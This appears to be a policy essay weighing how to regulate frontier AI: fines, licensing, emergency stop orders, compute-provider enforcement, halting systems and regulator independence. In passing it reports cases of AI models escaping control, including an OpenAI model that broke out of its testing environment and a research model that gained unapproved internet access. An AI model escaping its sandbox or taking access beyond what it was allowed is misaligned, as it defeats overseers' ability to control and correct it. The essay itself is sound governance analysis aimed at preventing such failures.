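The penalties for defying an order have to exceed what the company would gain by keeping the model on sale. Suppose one model brings in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, or $37 million a day, and $15 million of that is left after the cost of running it. A company that defied a suspension would still make $5 million a day after paying the FRONTIER Act's daily fine of $10 million, but would lose $5 million a day under the Kill Switch Act, which would fine it $20 million. On these numbers, the FRONTIER Act's fine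 would not be enough to deter the company without the threat of criminal charges.

The suspension itself would cost much more than an ordinary fine, as it did for the owners of the idle reactors. If the company obeyed a 45-day order on the same model, it would lose about $675 million, while a single violation fined at $1 million a day over the same period would cost $45 million. But a developer usually sells several models, and its customers may switch to another of them, as McKesson's customers could when one of its warehouses stopped shipping opioids. If the company kept four-fifths of the income because customers switched, the order would cost it $135 million, still three times the fine.

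## What a frontier AI regulator would need

A suspension would cost a large developer more than most fines. But a regulator can order one only if it knows about the danger, and the order helps only if the model stops running. Some people want developers to obtain a licence before they train or release a frontier model. Others would let developers proceed without one if they meet published duties, which the regulator would enforce with fines and emergency stop orders. Opponents of both approaches fear that officials would misuse these powers.

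### The case for a licence

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that others soon copy or reproduce a new model's abilities. A fine comes after a violation, whereas a licence requires the developer to show beforehand that it meets safety standards, as a drug company does before it sells a drug.

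A licence for release may not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally while still testing them. A licence for development could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. There are precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate even for test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

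Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggested possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate. In 2023 they worried that it would overburden developers of the models that existed then. Advocates of licensing can now point to Mythos's hacking ability and the OpenAI model that broke out of its testing environment in July 2026. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) cited researchers' loss of control over AI agents as a reason for Congress to act. He introduced the MONITOR Act less than three months later.

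The campaign group ControlAI wants Britain to go further. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes requiring a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Large data centres would also need licences, as would companies that build applications on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic for applications that added no significant new ability. A board could order the shutdown of any model.

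Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A regulator with only an emergency power has to show that a model is dangerous, whereas an applicant for a licence has to show that its model is safe. But if the tests are too crude to show either, the regulator must refuse nearly every applicant or approve models on weak evidence. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that the tests were immature and wanted governments to invest in them first.

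### The case for duties and an emergency stop

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois already rely on published duties. The FRONTIER Act would add audits and an emergency stop, but would not require developers to hold a licence. Its original sponsors wanted clear and uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork", according to Rep. Obernolte's office.

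Emergency orders delay fewer harmless models than licensing does. Suppose one new model in 50 is too dangerous to release and a review takes 60 days. Licensing would delay 49 harmless models by 60 days each to stop the dangerous one, while an emergency order would hold up only the dangerous one, provided the regulator spots it in time.

It also suits a regulator that still knows less than the companies. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with broad principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. It assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have the wrong incentives, and that officials can judge a company's practices better than they can prescribe them. This is a reason not to fix detailed licence conditions too early, but not a reason to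 reject licensing, since a licence could also rest on principles.

An emergency power can be too narrow to be useful. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for casualties and damage, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, notes that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the block, so its use would depend heavily on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent".

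Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic’s draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. In June, the department had needed only a letter to restrict Mythos. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the draft.

Some proposals fall between these two positions. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organisations said that the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards and that independent audits should be compulsory. They did not ask for licensing. The SAFE AI Act would also set binding standards without requiring every developer to apply for permission.

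### The case against both

Opponents fear that the largest developers would control their regulator. Anderljung and colleagues concede that a regulator with too little expertise is easier to capture, and that regulation can strengthen established companies. A licence that costs $20 million in testing and paperwork is a small expense for Anthropic but may be unaffordable for a new competitor. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, and a sceptic can reasonably ask whether it expected to benefit.

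Regulation may also arrive too late to fit the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay its biggest problem.

Political abuse is the most serious of these fears. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. If the criteria were secret, outsiders might never find out.

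But an administration could already do what these examples describe, without a licensing law. The June export controls relied on existing powers, and voting down every AI bill would leave those powers in place. An opponent who wants less political discretion would need Congress to restrict those powers. The Center for American Progress has the same fears and similarly wants Congress to act, by allowing temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional power to overrule the president.

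### What the permission would cover

Anderljung and colleagues note that a licence can cover an activity or a company. A company-wide licence would let a regulator remove a developer that kept lying to it, but the regulator would rarely dare to revoke the licence because doing so would take away every model the company sold. A licence for each release, as in the MONITOR Act, is easier to refuse but does not cover the company's own use of the model. ControlAI's training licence applies earlier, before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do. The drug agencies' experience with single factories and warehouses suggests licensing each stage of a model's life: a large training run, then use by the company's staff, then release. The regulator could refuse the next stage without closing the company. OpenAI already requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and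 from staff use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), though it conducts these reviews under its own rules.

### Inspections and incident reports

A regulator cannot respond to a fault that nobody reports, as the NRC found at Davis-Besse. Anderljung and colleagues suggest powers to demand information, visit sites and require audits, as well as protection for whistleblowers. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, and large ones to also report catastrophic risks from their models, including models in internal use. The bill's July text would give developers 72 hours to report loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. But it does not let officials demand documents beyond those reports, nor does it protect employees who come forward.

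The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would fill more of this gap. They would have less reason to please the developer than the MONITOR Act's independent organisations, though those organisations might find it easier to hire specialists. Stan reported that senators discussing a separate bill in September also disagreed about who should run the tests. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

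### Written criteria for each step

With published criteria, a developer knows what will happen if it breaks a rule, and favouritism is easier to see. Anderljung and colleagues offer a starting point by matching restrictions to a model's assessed risk.

| Assessment of the model | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Severe harm very unlikely, even if users later improve the model | No extra restrictions |
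| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Keep the weights from high-risk parties; watch closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses, but others safe | Check customers' identities; ban some applications; limit customers' ability to retrain the model |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | No release; protect the model from theft; consider deleting it |

This scale grades the model, so a regulator would need a second one for the developer's conduct. A published rule could set a warning for a company that reports a harmless fault two days late, and an immediate suspension and criminal referral for one that hides a test showing its model can help design a pathogen. The NRC similarly grades a broken pump separately from a lie about repairing it.

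Schuett and colleagues warn that principles are more expensive to enforce than specific rules. A developer can argue for months about whether its model was "safe", but not about whether it filed a report within 72 hours. A regulator could therefore start with precise rules on reports, records and access for inspectors, with fixed penalties for breaking them, and write rules about the models themselves once it has learned enough.

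### Partial stops

A regulator that can only withdraw a model entirely will hesitate to act on anything short of a disaster. With narrower powers, it could pause one training run, keep a model off the internet, stop the developer's staff from using it for AI research, limit it to known customers or disable one function. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would both allow some partial restrictions.

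OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop some of this work. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A developer would now struggle to convince a regulator that it could not interrupt a training run without ruining it.

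But OpenAI chose to pause, so the episode does not show that a regulator could make an unwilling company do the same. The 35 seconds are also counted from the order, so if staff take six hours to notice that a model has escaped, the total delay is still about six hours. The pause did not test what would happen if customers lost a model they used every day, and a company that can tolerate an 11-day pause might resist a 90-day order while its competitors kept training. The halting system also cannot reach a copy of the model on somebody else's computers.

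A regulator could require every large developer to have such a system and could test it without notice. ControlAI would make applicants for a training licence submit shutdown procedures.

### Copied and published models

In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against the terms of access. An order to Meta could not have retrieved those copies. The most reliable way to stop weights from spreading is therefore to act before they are published or stolen, by refusing permission to publish them or requiring strict security.

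Computing providers, which rent out the data centres where AI runs, can then help with enforcement. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that providers enforce AI rules much as airlines deny boarding to certain passengers and banks block suspicious payments. A provider could cut off a developer without a licence, refuse to run a banned model, or disable a system that spread itself from computer to computer.

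Providers already have much of the information they would need. Heim and colleagues think that providers can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing it has used. The same data do not show what the model was trained on or whether anyone tested it. A provider would therefore be more likely to notice a huge training run than a banned model that a customer had renamed.

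Developers could move to countries with looser rules, so Heim and colleagues want governments to adopt the scheme together. Some developers own their data centres or work closely with a provider. Google, for instance, would have to enforce the rules against itself, so the regulator would need its own inspectors there. Running one copy of a model takes far less computing than training it, so a determined user might avoid commercial providers.

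ControlAI's proposed licence for data centres would give the regulator direct power over providers, who would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. The threshold is a capacity of 10¹⁷ operations per second. A data centre at that threshold would need more than three years at full speed to reach the 10²⁵ operations that require a training licence, so the rule would cover many centres that could not train a frontier model quickly but might run a copied one. It would also burden many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Penalties for providers would need to escalate too, because revoking a big provider's licence could cut off thousands of innocent customers.

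### Hospitals and other dependent users

A hospital may rely on a model to summarise patients' records, and a public agency may use one to process benefit claims. If the regulator shuts down such a model overnight, patients or claimants who had no part in the violation could suffer. The regulator will foresee this and may hesitate, or grant exemptions that weaken the threat of a shutdown, as the FDA did for drug factories it had banned.

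The power to stop a model has had more attention than the effect on users who depend on it. Neither ControlAI's proposal nor the September letter to the Senate addresses what would happen to them. The FRONTIER Act's power to restrict a model leaves room for exemptions, but a regulator would need to know in advance which users were likely to need one.

The regulator could require developers to keep an older, approved model ready for essential users in case it suspends the current one. This can be easier than replacing a drug factory, since the developer may be able to switch a hospital to the earlier version in hours. The hospital would have to test that version beforehand, and the plan would fail if both models had the same fault. The developer would also keep some of its income, which weakens the suspension as a punishment, but the regulator can impose a separate fine and should not harm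 patients to deter developers.

### Staff and independence

The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory testing of each model by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a release, and developers could release a model if testing missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as effective as the centre's staff and tools allowed. If developers submitted 30 models a year and the centre could finish testing only 20, developers could release the other ten without full testing.

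Under a licensing system, the ten models would have to wait to be tested. Understaffing would then hurt developers and their customers instead of exposing the public to untested models. Developers would have a reason to lobby for a larger testing budget, but they might also lobby for weaker tests. The regulator could charge developers for its inspectors' time, as the NRC does, so its budget would grow with its workload.

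To reduce capture, Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating officials between roles, consulting a wide range of interest groups and making officials wait before they take industry jobs. The regulator also needs separate protection from political pressure. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary in charge without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and it sets aside no money for the job. An official whom the Secretary can dismiss at any time would find it hard to refuse a political order.

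Outside evaluators have their own conflict of interest. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has reason to avoid upsetting its client. The regulator could remove much of that pressure by assigning evaluators itself and collecting their fees from the developers.

### Courts and prosecutors

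Judges can review an order to stop before or after it takes effect. Anthropic's draft would have a judge review it first, which protects the company but could leave a dangerous model running during the litigation. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would let the developer challenge the order afterwards. Later review can satisfy the Constitution if it is prompt. Here it would have to be very quick, because a decision after 60 days is little use against a 45-day order. The regulator would need written reasons and test results ready on the first day, as the DEA learned in the Cardinal Health case.

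The power to refer cases to prosecutors matters most when people lie or defy the regulator's orders. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI systems can break the link between control and responsibility when they choose how to reach a goal. If a model does something that its developer neither wanted nor expected, prosecutors will struggle to prove that any manager intended it. They can more easily prove that a manager hid a test result or defied an order to stop, which the FRONTIER Act would make a crime if it was wilful. Developers would have to keep records of what their models did and who knew about it, or investigators would have little evidence to give prosecutors.

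### A failure that cannot be undone

An enforcement pyramid relies on the regulator getting another chance after a milder response fails. That is reasonable for a factory that slightly exceeds its pollution limit each month, but an AI model might cause a catastrophe the first time something goes wrong. Suppose a missing safeguard gives each new model a 1 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm. If the regulator responds to five successive models with advice, a letter, a settlement, a small fine and a larger fine, the chance of irreversible harm reaches about 5 per cent before the regulator suspends anything.

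Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event no longer manages risk effectively when AI acts autonomously, because people cannot predict its actions or get a reliable explanation of them. Their paper, which Microsoft helped to fund, is mainly about firms that use AI in fields such as finance and data protection, where compensation can repair many of the harms. Their argument is stronger for irreparable harms.

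Defenders of the pyramid can reply, following Baldwin and Black, that a regulator may start at the top. It could stop the model with an emergency order and then use persuasion to get it fixed.

This reply works only if someone recognises the danger in time and the law lets the regulator act on incomplete evidence. Suppose that stopping a model would cost a total of $500 million across everyone affected. If the accident would cause $1 billion in damage, stopping the model is worthwhile only when the chance of the accident is above 50 per cent. If it would cause $100 billion, a chance above 0.5 per cent is enough. If the law requires the same proof of imminent danger in both cases, the regulator will have to wait too long in the second.

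Anderljung and colleagues give an example of conduct that might justify the most severe penalties, in which a company repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, ignores explicit instructions and causes billions of dollars in damage. A penalty at that point can deter other companies but comes too late to prevent the harm. For the few activities that could cause such damage on the first attempt, a licence has a clear advantage over an emergency order, because the regulator can withhold permission while it is still unsure about the risk.

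The lower steps would still be useful for those activities. A late incident report may reflect poor paperwork, or it may be the first sign that a developer is losing control of a model. A regulator that responds promptly is more likely to find out which before the next training run.
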